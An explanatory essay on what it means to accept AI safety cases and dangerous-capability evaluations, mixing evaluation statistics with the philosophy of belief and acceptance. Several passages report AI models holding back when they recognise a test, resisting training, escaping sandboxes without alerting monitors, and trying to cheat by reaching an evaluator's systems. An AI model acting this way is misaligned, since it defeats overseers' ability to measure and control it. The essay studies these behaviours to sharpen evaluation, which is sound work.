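# What it means to accept a safety case or a dangerous-capability evaluation

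## What the two kinds of report claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. AI companies produce both kinds of report when deciding whether to release a model, and sometimes when deciding whether to go on training one. Directors, regulators, outside assessors and researchers who want to build on the result then have to decide whether to accept the report's claims.

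Safety cases and dangerous-capability evaluations often come together, because test results are often the main evidence in an AI safety case. But their claims differ greatly in scope, and this causes much of the difficulty in accepting them.

### The safety case

Engineers usually divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The top-level claim is the single conclusion that the case argues for. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, gives a sample top-level claim that it is safe to restart a reactor "with the graphite in its current condition" and run it for a set number of years at normal power.

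Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because "safe" and "current condition" are too vague. So the operator breaks it into narrower claims. It might claim that the cracks in the graphite are no worse than a given level, that the control rods still drop freely into a core with that much cracking, and that the cracking will stay below that level for the whole period. These claims can be checked against evidence such as inspection records, rig tests and measurements of how fast the graphite ages. The arguments are the reasons why the narrow claims together amount to the broad one, and why each piece of evidence is relevant to its claim. According to the guide, evidence has no value until somebody links it to a claim.

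A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons that would, if true, undermine a claim or a step in the argument for it. For example, if the inspectors looked at only a tenth of the core, then even with good photographs, the worst cracks may be in the part they didn't inspect.

The safety case began in British nuclear regulation. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites in 1959 and revised the law in 1965, the year from which most accounts date the safety case. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace its spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, to the railways in 1994 as the government privatised them, and to defence equipment from the mid-1990s. Instead of complying with detailed rules written by the regulator, an operator had to show that it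 had met a goal the regulator set. Hudson (1994), in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, explained that after November 1995 it would be an offence to run an offshore installation without a safety case approved by the government's safety executive.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the idea to advanced AI. They sorted the possible arguments into four families, illustrated by reasons to believe a diamond is safe from a robber. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm might vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, described how companies and regulators might use safety cases. They insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, so a list of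 the good practices a developer followed does not qualify, and that readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI safety cases have lost some of the discipline of older ones. An aircraft maker's case rests on design decisions made from the start, while an AI developer's rests mostly on having found no problem in the finished model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also says that AI safety cases tend to be based on what a model can do, without reference to any specific setting where people will use it. This is a real gap because the definition of a safety case includes "in a stated setting".

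### The dangerous-capability evaluation

An evaluation starts from a harm and works backwards. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the harm is that an AI system steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a more powerful and badly behaved model, perhaps by breaking into the laboratory's servers. Testing that directly would be reckless, so the evaluators use a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. They give the AI system a list of relevant information and ask it to find weaknesses in a login system. If it cannot do even that, the reasoning goes, it cannot carry out the theft.

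Success at the proxy task is easy to interpret because it shows that the model can do the task. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or may not have been asked in the right way. Evaluators therefore try to get the model to show the most it can do during a test, which is called elicitation. They can give it better prompts, better tools, and software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan and act over many steps. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of people doing the task. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues called fine-tuning the gold standard for showing that a model lacks an ability, but listed several ways it could go wrong. The examples may be too few, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that none of them shows. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training.

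The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, runs evaluations on simulated company networks. One evaluation takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 of the 32 steps on average. The average is useful because a model that always fails at the last step gets the same zero for completion as one that always fails at the first, though it is much closer to being dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call a model's distance from danger the margin of safety and recommend measuring it with easier versions of the task.

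How a company responds to the result usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 the company wrote that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model, Astra. That differs from finding that Astra has reached it, though a cautious company may treat the two alike, a practice known as precautionary classification.

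### From a score to a decision

An invented example shows how much a decision requires beyond a test result. A company tests its model M in 300 independent attempts at a complete network intrusion, and none succeeds. The report claims that M succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 100, and the company wants to release M.

The observed score is 0 out of 300. Accepting it means accepting that the company made the attempts, started each one afresh, and counted correctly. An auditor with the logs could check most of this.

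"Fewer than 1 in 100" is a different kind of claim, about what M can do, including in attempts that nobody made. Getting from the test results to this claim requires some statistical assumptions, but the bigger assumptions are about M and the task. The company's engineers must have drawn out something close to M's best performance, and M must not have been holding back. If the reader takes the figure to cover real company networks, the test network must also resemble them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this last step substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim about real hacking with one about a set of test tasks. The template lists the assumption that the tasks are representative as a separate claim beside the argument, where a reviewer can challenge it.

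The claim about risk needs still more evidence. Goemans and colleagues build each risk scenario from an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, the model helps a person with no technical training become as effective as a junior security professional at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. M worked alone in all 300 attempts, so the result shows almost nothing about how much M would help such a person. The risk also depends on the number of attempts. A true success rate of 1 in 200 is consistent with the company's claim, but 10,000 attempts at that rate would produce about 50 break-ins.

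A high score may also overstate the risk from the public product if the model was tested without its safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into a harder simulated network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and they caution that the results do not describe performance with those safeguards on, as in public deployment.

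Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer cannot test in advance for attacks that nobody has thought of. They rely on watching for these attacks after release and on a promise to revise the safety case. They also point out that several risks, each acceptable alone, may add up to an unacceptable one.

Finally, somebody has to judge that the risk is tolerable, and no test measures that. Two sensible people could agree on every fact about M and still disagree on this judgement. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their template because it is normative and has to weigh the system's benefits too. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance of catastrophe during the period of use. Both papers offer their numbers only as illustrations,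 but if that period is a year, the two limits differ by a factor of ten thousand.

British industry has a rule for deciding how much risk to accept, which Sujan and colleagues trace to a 1949 court case over a coal worker's death. Some risks are too great to accept, and others are too small to need action. For everything in between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. AI developers could borrow this principle, but they would need a rough estimate of the risk, which is hard to get from M's score.

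So a director who says "I accept the evaluation" may have accepted only that 300 attempts failed. An evaluation on its own supports a claim about what a model can do. A safety case must also address the risk in a particular setting and compare that risk with a standard, which someone else often sets. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that a system's provider supply evidence of its capabilities and known limitations, and that the deployer justify applying that evidence to the local setting. A hospital that buys M would therefore have to explain why the company's evidence applies there, rather than simply forward the company's report to its own board.

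### Declaring the assumptions

In practice, developers leave most of these assumptions unwritten. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should require developers to publish a list of what their evaluations assume and justify each item, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Developers could withhold details from the public if publishing them would be dangerous, for instance by pointing attackers to a new method.

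For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart name three central assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task either, and the elicitation was adequate. They think a developer might be able to defend these assumptions when the worry is human misuse, because the evaluators can compare themselves with the likely attackers and give themselves advantages over them, such as a version of the model without safety training. They are much more doubtful when the worry is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human would, and the evaluators would need to get close to the true limit of its abilities.

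Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers expect lesser abilities to appear before the dangerous ones and warn them to stop in time. This works only if the lesser abilities do come first, and enough training separates the two for periodic tests to detect the lesser abilities before the dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists for predicting whether there will be such a gap or how large it will be.

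For M, the company would have to write down something like "a model that cannot complete the test intrusion cannot do serious damage to a real company's network by any other route." That claim looks doubtful, because M could fail every attempt at a complete intrusion and still be very good at writing emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords.

Barnett and Thiergart would also let regulators halt development if the list of assumptions is missing or the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they ask that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so the rule as written would stop a good deal of work. Someone who finds that too strict can still adopt the disclosure requirement, which takes little effort and does not depend on the power to halt development. Barnett and Thiergart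 argue that without the justifications, evaluation results support no conclusions beyond the specific tests, but they do not want fewer evaluations.

### What a claim has to fix

A claim also needs a defined scope before anyone can accept it. "M succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 100" leaves out which version of M was tested, what tools it had, and what it was tested against. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to specify the system, how people will get access to it, the safeguards, the changes that would call for a new case, and how long the case is valid. An evaluation result needs much the same information, plus a description of how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

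The version matters because abilities can change sharply from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network every time and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so "OpenAI's model cannot do this" was true only of the earlier version. Access matters because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights anybody can download and modify. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a safety case for an open model to account for developments further in the future.

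A model can become more capable without any retraining as the tools and prompting techniques around it improve. A report's claims therefore hold only for a limited period, which is easy to overlook because the model's weights stay fixed. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of such improvements and a certain amount of extra training. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to prepare a new case.

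Here is what the company might fix for M. All the details are invented, like M itself.

| What the claim must fix | Model M |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, with no further training |
| Task and success | A complete intrusion, from first access to full control of the network |
| Tools and elicitation | A command line, standard security software and a time limit for each attempt; engineers improved the prompts and scaffolding beforehand but did not fine-tune M |
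| Safeguards | Off |
| Users | None: M works alone |
| Setting | One simulated company network, without active defenders |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until the company changes M, its tools or its scaffolding, if that is sooner |

Written out in full, the claim is that the tested version of M, working alone with its safeguards off and with the listed tools, prompts and time limit, succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts at a complete intrusion into the simulated network. The company vouches for this figure for six months, or until it changes M, its tools or its scaffolding, whichever comes first. A customer who plans to fine-tune M on records of past break-ins can see from this wording that the claim does not cover the fine-tuned model.

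## Believing, assuming and acting: three ways to accept a claim

Once the claim about M specifies a version, a setting and an expiry date, people can accept it in three ways. An engineer might believe it, with confidence based only on evidence. A researcher might take it as a working assumption, using it as a premise in further research for a limited purpose, whether or not he believes it. A director might act on it without having to believe it. She would do what would be right if the claim were true, because the stakes make that the better choice.

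All three could say "I accept the report" in the same meeting without anyone noticing that they meant different things. Philosophers have studied the difference mostly with courtrooms and laboratories in mind. They tend to use "acceptance" for an attitude that contrasts with belief. Here the word is broader and includes believing a report.

### Feeling that a claim is true, and treating it as true

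Most of this work starts from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). According to Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true when the subject comes up, whether or not one is willing to act, speak or reason accordingly. Accepting a claim means having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. Someone with this policy uses the claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true.

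A defence lawyer may feel strongly that her client is guilty but still treat his innocence as given in her legal work and build her case on it. Dellsén points out in *Reconstructed Empiricism* that she can decide to do this, whereas deciding to feel that he is innocent would be hard and perhaps impossible. Cohen raises the same issue about juries, asking whether a verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept.

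Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, compares belief and acceptance point by point. Nobody can believe at will that his trousers are on fire, even for a large amount of money. Beliefs aim at truth, so a person who lets his wishes shape a belief is a wishful thinker or a self-deceiver. A reasonable person's beliefs follow the evidence and fit together. They also come in degrees, which Engel treats as subjective probabilities that show in how a person would gamble. By contrast, a person can decide to accept a claim because it is useful, even against the evidence and his other beliefs. Acceptance also has no degrees, because in a given context he either uses the claim as a premise or he doesn't.

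McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, explain that someone who accepts a claim in Cohen's sense must also treat as true whatever he concedes to follow from it. Suppose the researcher takes it as given that M succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 100 on the test network. He hasn't really accepted that claim unless he also takes it as given that 10,000 such attempts would produce fewer than 100 intrusions on average.

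There are also limits to what a person can choose to accept. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston describes the defensive captain of an American football team, who thinks the other side will most likely send a runner into the middle of the line. He isn't sure, but he accepts the prediction and positions his players accordingly. Alston says the captain could not have accepted just any prediction, given what he knows about his opponents. Alston also thinks that accepting a claim takes a more positive attitude than adopting it as a working hypothesis. Cohen's definition is broader and includes positing and postulating, so the researcher's working assumption about M counts as acceptance for Cohen but might not for Alston.

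### What changes with the context

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is also relevant. Engel retells one of his examples, in which a woman who wants to build a house gets estimates from plumbers, carpenters and others, and is unsure whether she can afford the whole project. She accepts the highest estimates and works out whether she has the money to start, though she doesn't believe the house will cost that much. If she were offered a bet on the final cost, with a prize for the closest guess, she would reason differently.

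The security team at M's company could plan in the same way. It might design its defences for a success rate of 1 in 100, the highest rate the claim allows, while its members privately expect a much lower one. Bratman ties this kind of reasoning to planning. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their later selves, so they settle part of a plan and fill in the rest as they go. A shared premise helps because several teams can build on it without first agreeing on the odds.

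Belief shouldn't shift from one occasion to the next without new evidence. Engel says it would be absurd to believe on Wednesdays that Hong Kong is noisy and not to believe it on Sundays. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter contrasts this with Cohen's lawyer, who might treat her client as innocent during the trial and stop doing so over brunch with friends. If an engineer vouches for the claim about M at the release meeting and doubts it at the security review an hour later, with no new evidence, then in at least one of those meetings she was not reporting a belief.

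### What changes with the stakes

Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, reads Cohen's notion of acceptance as a commitment to a policy of action. His best-known example, which McKaughan and Elliott quote, concerns a man who believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to aim it at a loved one's head and pull the trigger. He might quite reasonably refuse to rely on that belief in deciding whether to take the money.

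The offer changes what happens if he is wrong, but it gives him no evidence about whether there is a bullet in the gun, so he has no reason to become less confident. McKaughan and Elliott conclude that a person deciding whether to accept a claim can legitimately consider his values and tolerance for risk, as well as whether he thinks the claim is true. An evaluator could be 95% confident of the claim about M and still refuse to run M on a machine connected to the company's live network, even if doing so would save an afternoon's work.

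McKaughan and Elliott also mention the reverse case, in which people rely on something they have no good reason to believe. After a mine collapses, rescuers may keep searching as though the trapped workers are alive, because giving up would be terrible if they were. Engel cites an older example from Kant, about a doctor whose patient is in danger from an unknown illness. The doctor judges from the symptoms that it is phthisis (tuberculosis) and treats it as that, while admitting that another doctor might diagnose it more accurately.

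Soter notes that some philosophers let the threshold for justified belief vary with the moral stakes. On their view, the offer might mean that the gun's owner is no longer justified in believing that the gun is unloaded. Soter's own proposal is that the person keeps the belief but blocks its usual effects on reasoning and action, using the same mental mechanisms that people use to control their emotional reactions. This fits the gun case well. But beliefs guide people by default, without conscious supervision, so an engineer who believes that M can't break in will tend to rely on that belief whenever she is busy or tired. If the company wants her to keep M isolated anyway, a written rule is safer than depending on her good intentions.

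### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen made a similar distinction for scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his 1980 definition, on which "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if what it says about observable things and events is true. On this view, a physicist can accept the theory of electrons while staying neutral about whether electrons exist, but she must still believe that the theory gets every instrument reading right, including those nobody has taken yet.

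Accepting a theory also involves a commitment. Van Fraassen explains in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) that scientists use the accepted theory to guide the design of experiments and require new theories to be compatible with it. He adds that nobody can coherently make this commitment while actively disbelieving that the theory is reliable in practice.

M offers a rough parallel. An engineer can believe that M will keep failing the test intrusion without believing any particular explanation. M may lack the skill, or it may recognise the test and hold back. Both explanations fit the 300 failures and would fit 300 more on the same network. The parallel is only rough because van Fraassen means things that nobody can observe without instruments, whereas the difference between these explanations could show up plainly once M worked outside the test.

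*Acceptance Without Belief* (Maher 1990) reports a dispute over whether van Fraassen's position makes sense. Most critics argued that it violates principles of inductive inference or of rationality, which would make it unwise to follow but not impossible. Simon Blackburn, Sam Mitchell and Paul Horwich went further, arguing that accepting a theory, as van Fraassen describes it, is the same as believing it. If so, he is asking scientists to both believe a theory and not believe it, which is impossible.

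Maher thinks this charge fails. Van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, so the question is whether accepting a theory requires giving it a high probability of being true. Van Fraassen isn't committed to saying that it does, and Maher agrees that it doesn't. But he thinks van Fraassen is wrong to require a high probability that the theory is empirically adequate. He also says that van Fraassen's reason for thinking science aims at empirical adequacy, rather than truth, depends on too crude a theory of rational choice.

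Dellsén gives an example that supports Maher's first criticism. Alyssa is a deeply religious biologist who uses Darwin's theory of natural selection as a premise in her explanations and predictions at work. Her convictions prevent her from believing any of it, even that it fits the observable facts. She may think she ought to believe parts of it because the evidence is overwhelming, but she can't. Someone like Alyssa is surely possible, so a person can accept a theory in Cohen's sense without believing any of it.

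### Is belief just readiness to act?

The charge against van Fraassen rests on a general argument that threatens the whole distinction between belief and acceptance. As Dellsén puts it, to believe a claim is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and to accept it is to be disposed to behave in the same ways. Paul Teller reached a similar conclusion from the other direction, arguing that what van Fraassen calls belief is really acceptance.

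Suppose two directors vote to release M. Both defend the decision in public, and both refuse to pay for more testing. One says she believes the claim about M, and the other says he is only acting on it. An objector would ask how they differ, apart from the words they use.

One reply is that they behave differently elsewhere. Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance without Belief*, grants that belief and acceptance are both dispositions to behave in the same way, but says that belief is involuntary and independent of context, while acceptance is voluntary and depends on context. Dellsén gives the example of Bertie, who uses Darwin's theory at work exactly as Alyssa does but also believes that it fits the observable facts. Outside work, Bertie will normally be inclined to say that the theory's observable predictions are correct, and Alyssa won't. So even someone who defines belief entirely by its causes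 and effects can distinguish it from acceptance. A private bet on M's true success rate might be enough to tell the two directors apart.

The two attitudes also begin differently. A person can decide to adopt a policy of using a theory, which Dellsén compares to deciding to become a vegetarian or to exercise three times a week, but making oneself feel that the theory is true would take some special feat.

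Alston concedes more to the objector. He lists six tendencies that come with believing a claim: to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so, to believe what follows from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to act as if it were true. According to Alston, someone who accepts the claim without believing it has all of these tendencies except the feeling that it is so, though often less firmly, and accepts what follows from the claim rather than believing it. This account fits his football captain, who thinks his prediction is likely, much better than it fits the lawyer, who would hardly be surprised to learn that her client did it.

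The objection does have some force against a person who always relies on a claim, in every setting and however harmful an error would be. If he says he doesn't believe it, the feeling he reports is almost the only evidence that he doesn't. But few people will accept the claim about M so completely. The researcher relies on it in one project and the director in one decision, and both have plenty of other occasions to show whether they believe it.

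### Holding, adopting and endorsing

Lacey (2015), in *‘Holding’ And ‘Endorsing’ Claims In The Course Of Scientific Activities*, makes a different division, using the controversies over genetically modified crops as his main illustration. He distinguishes three attitudes that people may take towards claims at different moments of scientific work. McKaughan and Elliott set out his definitions:

- To *hold* a claim is to treat it as part of the stock of established scientific knowledge. This requires that scientists have dealt with every objection raised against it and do not reasonably expect any more.
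- To *adopt* a claim is to choose it over the rival claims in some field "for the sake of giving direction to on-going research".
- To *endorse* a claim is to treat the evidence for it as strong enough that nobody should challenge the legitimacy of actions informed by it on the ground that the claim "has insufficient empirical support".

Lacey gives ethical and social values a different role in each. They have no part in deciding whether a claim is worthy of being held. They can help decide which claim to adopt, because one theory may be better suited than another to studying something that matters to people. They matter a great deal in endorsing a claim, because the amount of evidence needed depends on how serious an error would be.

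Holding corresponds roughly to belief, adopting to a working assumption, and endorsing to acting on a report. For example, an engineer can be 90% confident of the claim about M and still expect a colleague to object next week that M had recognised the test. She believes the claim, but by Lacey's standard nobody can hold it yet.

Adopting a claim comes closest to its counterpart, making a working assumption, but adopting involves comparing the claim with its rivals. A researcher might assume that M nearly always fails without considering any rival claim, just because the assumption makes a calculation possible.

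Endorsing a claim requires more than acting on it. If a critic tells the rescuers at the mine that they have very little evidence that anyone is alive, they can agree and keep digging. A director who approves a short, closely watched trial of M can also admit that the evidence is weak and defend the trial by pointing out that she can stop it at once. But if she has endorsed the claim about M as a basis for the trial, she can't admit this without withdrawing her endorsement.

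Lacey also denies that holding, adopting or endorsing reduces to acceptance as Cohen defines it. For holding and endorsing, the definitions suggest that this is because both involve judging how good the evidence is, whereas Cohen's lawyer makes no such judgement about her client's innocence. Working assumptions and acting on a report fit Cohen's definition much better, because he speaks of premises for deciding what to do or think. The researcher is deciding what to think, and the director is deciding what to do.

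Because an endorsement rests partly on values, Lacey wants the public to give scientists' endorsements of claims about risk significant weight in policy decisions, but not to treat them as decisive. The same reasoning applies to a company that endorses the claim about its own model. A customer who would be harmed by a break-in may reasonably demand more evidence than a company that is keen to sell would.

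### The three ways compared

Most of the rows in this table come from Engel's contrasts. The columns for assuming and acting, neither of which requires belief, differ mainly in the person's aim.

| | Believing the claim | Using it as a working assumption | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To be right about M | To make progress in a piece of research | To choose well, given what each mistake would cost |
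| Degree | Any level of confidence | In or out: the study either uses the premise or does not | The person acts or does not, but can choose a smaller action, such as a limited trial |
| Voluntariness | Not under direct control | Chosen | Chosen |
| Dependence on context | Stays the same from one meeting to the next | Limited to the study | Limited to the decision |
| Role of the stakes | No reason for more or less confidence, though they can be a reason to collect more evidence | Help decide whether the assumption is safe enough for the purpose | Help decide how much evidence is enough |
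| What ends it | Evidence against the claim | The end of the study, or a sign that the assumption is spoiling the results | A change in the evidence, the stakes or the available options |

The row on degree is the most open to dispute. Engel treats acceptance as all or nothing, while van Fraassen thinks it can be stronger or weaker. McKaughan and Elliott summarise Daniel Steel's argument that people can accept a probability as well as a plain claim. Someone who knows that a phobia or bias distorts her confidence can choose to reason with a more sensible figure. A director who has just read about a terrible cyberattack might use the evaluators' estimate for M in her planning, even though she feels much more pessimistic. Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey disputed in the 1950s whether scientists should accept claims at all or only report probabilities.

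### Finding out which one a person has taken

People seldom announce which kind of acceptance they mean, and they may not have thought about it. A few questions usually bring it out:

- If further testing could settle M's true success rate, at what odds would you bet that it is below 1 in 100?
- Would you say the same about M in a meeting about something else?
- If a mistake cost ten times as much, would you still accept the claim?
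- Could you have decided the other way this morning, on the same evidence?
- If a critic called the evidence thin, would you have to disagree?

The engineer believes the claim. She offers nine-to-one odds on it and would offer the same odds in any setting. If an error would do more harm, she would ask for more tests, but she wouldn't be less confident while she waited for them. She read the logs this morning and found herself convinced, without feeling that she had decided anything. She would dispute the critic's remark, because if the evidence is thin, her confidence is too high.

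The researcher accepts the claim as a working assumption. He is training a program to tell successful intrusions from failed ones and needs thousands of examples of failure, so he runs M on the test network and labels every session "failed" without checking it. He thinks the claim is about as likely to be false as true, because he suspects that M can do better with other prompts. This doubt hardly affects his work, since he uses the tested prompts and a few wrong labels among thousands will do little harm. He could have used another model or checked the sessions by hand. He would refuse to vouch for the claim in a meeting about whether to release M.

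The director is acting on the claim. She would bet on it at two to one, and she has approved a one-month trial with twenty customers, under constant monitoring. She tells the critic that the evidence is thin, but that she approved the trial because the customers need the product and she can switch M off within minutes. She would refuse if a mistake would do ten times as much harm or if she couldn't withdraw M.

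People's reasons for accepting a claim can mislead us about whether they believe it. Van Fraassen imagines someone who believes in angels only because the idea is comforting. The belief is flawed, since comfort doesn't make angels any more likely to exist, but it is still a belief. Similarly, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the release may have talked himself into believing the claim about M. If he has, he will bet his own money on it and repeat it to his family.

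The answers can also differ because one person may take more than one of these attitudes to the same claim. The engineer who offers odds of nine to one may also refuse to connect M to the live network. She is in the same position as the man with the gun, and a colleague would be wrong to conclude from her refusal that she secretly doubts the test results.

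## What it takes to believe an evaluation result

The 300 failures justify part of the engineer's confidence when she offers nine-to-one odds on the claim about M, because a model that succeeded often would be unlikely to fail 300 times in a row. The rest depends on whether the attempts brought out what M can do, and she can't learn that from more attempts of the same kind.

### How much 300 failures show

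If M's true success rate is p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. If p is 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a model that succeeds 1 time in 100 would still fail all 300 attempts, as M did, in about one test out of twenty.

Statisticians often ask instead how high p could be before the result became too unlikely, usually meaning a probability below 5%. They solve (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on M's success rate. It is just under the company's 1% target, and 298 failures in a row would not have been enough to meet that target.

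The bound describes how surprising the failures would be if M were good at the task, but the engineer wants the probability that M's rate is below 1%, given the failures. For this she needs a prior, the probabilities she gave to the possible rates before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She weights each rate p by the probability of 300 failures at that rate, which is (1 − p)^300. The weights over all rates add up to 1/301, so she multiplies by 301 to turn them into probabilities. The probability that M's rate is below 1% is then 1 − 0.99^301, or about 0.951.

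A different prior could change her answer, though often only slightly. If she had ruled out every rate above 10% before the test, her answer would still be 0.951, because 300 failures make those rates almost impossible. Her answer would be lower if she had good reason to expect a rate slightly above 1%.

Smaller tests show much less. A model with a 1% success rate has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so a test of that size would miss the ability 37% of the time. An attacker who runs such a model 100 times will also probably succeed at least once.

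The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step network only ten times. If all ten attempts had failed, the upper bound on the model's success rate would have been 26%. Three succeeded, and Tech Jack Solutions, a website that covers the institute's tests, reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six out of ten a month later. The apparent doubling could be chance, because a model with a steady success rate of 45% would score three or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in about another quarter.

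### Doubt about the test itself

The 0.951 applies to the claim as the company wrote it, for this version of M with these prompts and this time limit on this network. Most people who rely on the claim will want to believe something broader, that M cannot do better.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the test did not measure what M can do, and gives the claim no credit in that case. Her confidence falls to 0.90 × 0.951 = 0.856, or odds of about six to one. More attempts would hardly help, because even 3,000 failures, which would remove almost all the statistical doubt, could not raise her confidence above 0.90.

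| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Confidence that the rate is under 1%, if the test is sound | The same, with a 10% chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.105 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.638 | 0.574 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.951 | 0.856 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | more than 0.999 | 0.900 |

It is strict to count nothing for the case where the test was useless. Even in that case, the engineer may think there is an even chance that M's rate is below 1%, perhaps because earlier models were very bad at intrusions. She can then add 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and reach 0.906, which is enough for her nine-to-one odds. But the extra 0.05 comes from sources other than the test.

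She would do better to work on reducing the 10%. If she can halve it to 5%, the original 300 attempts give her 0.904, slightly more than 3,000 attempts would give her at 10%.

The 10% also has to be her doubt about the test after seeing the results. Suppose it was her doubt beforehand, and that a faulty test would make M fail every time. With a uniform prior on M's success rate, a sound test had only a 1 in 301 chance of producing no successes, so the 300 failures would raise her doubt from 10% to about 97%. Most people should raise their doubt by less, because they usually have reasons to expect failure that a uniform prior ignores, but they should still raise it. If the company's previous model got through this network in a third of its attempts and M never does, she should check the test before accepting the result.

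### Weak elicitation

If M needs an hour more than the test's time limit, it will fail all 300 attempts, but may succeed the first time a customer lets it run overnight. Better tools or fine-tuning could also let it succeed at a task it failed in the test. The engineers' choices apply to all 300 attempts, so a bad choice affects every one of them.

A model that refuses a task can also look like one that can't do it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's tests of how easily a monitoring program can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. In one experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with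 its safeguards off. The model refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts.

The institute excluded refusals when it calculated the 45% score. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score to about 16%, assuming the model refused equally often in every sandbox. Both figures are correct, but only the higher one approximates what the model can do.

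The same correction would greatly weaken the claim about M. If M had refused in 64% of its 300 attempts, only 108 would be real attempts. The upper bound would rise from 0.99% to 2.7%, and confidence that the rate is under 1% would fall from 0.951 to 0.67, even before accounting for any doubt about the test. Before believing the claim, an engineer should therefore read a sample of the failed attempts to see how M failed. Refusals, crashed tools and attempts that ran out of time halfway through are poor evidence that M lacks the skill.

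Sometimes a model fails an evaluation because the task is impossible. The AI Security Institute once accidentally misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that no one could complete it. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems, which triggered a security alert. A model that gave up would have drawn less attention, and its failures might have been reported as evidence of inability. The obvious precaution is to have a human expert complete the task in exactly the same setup before the model tries it.

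### Underperforming on purpose

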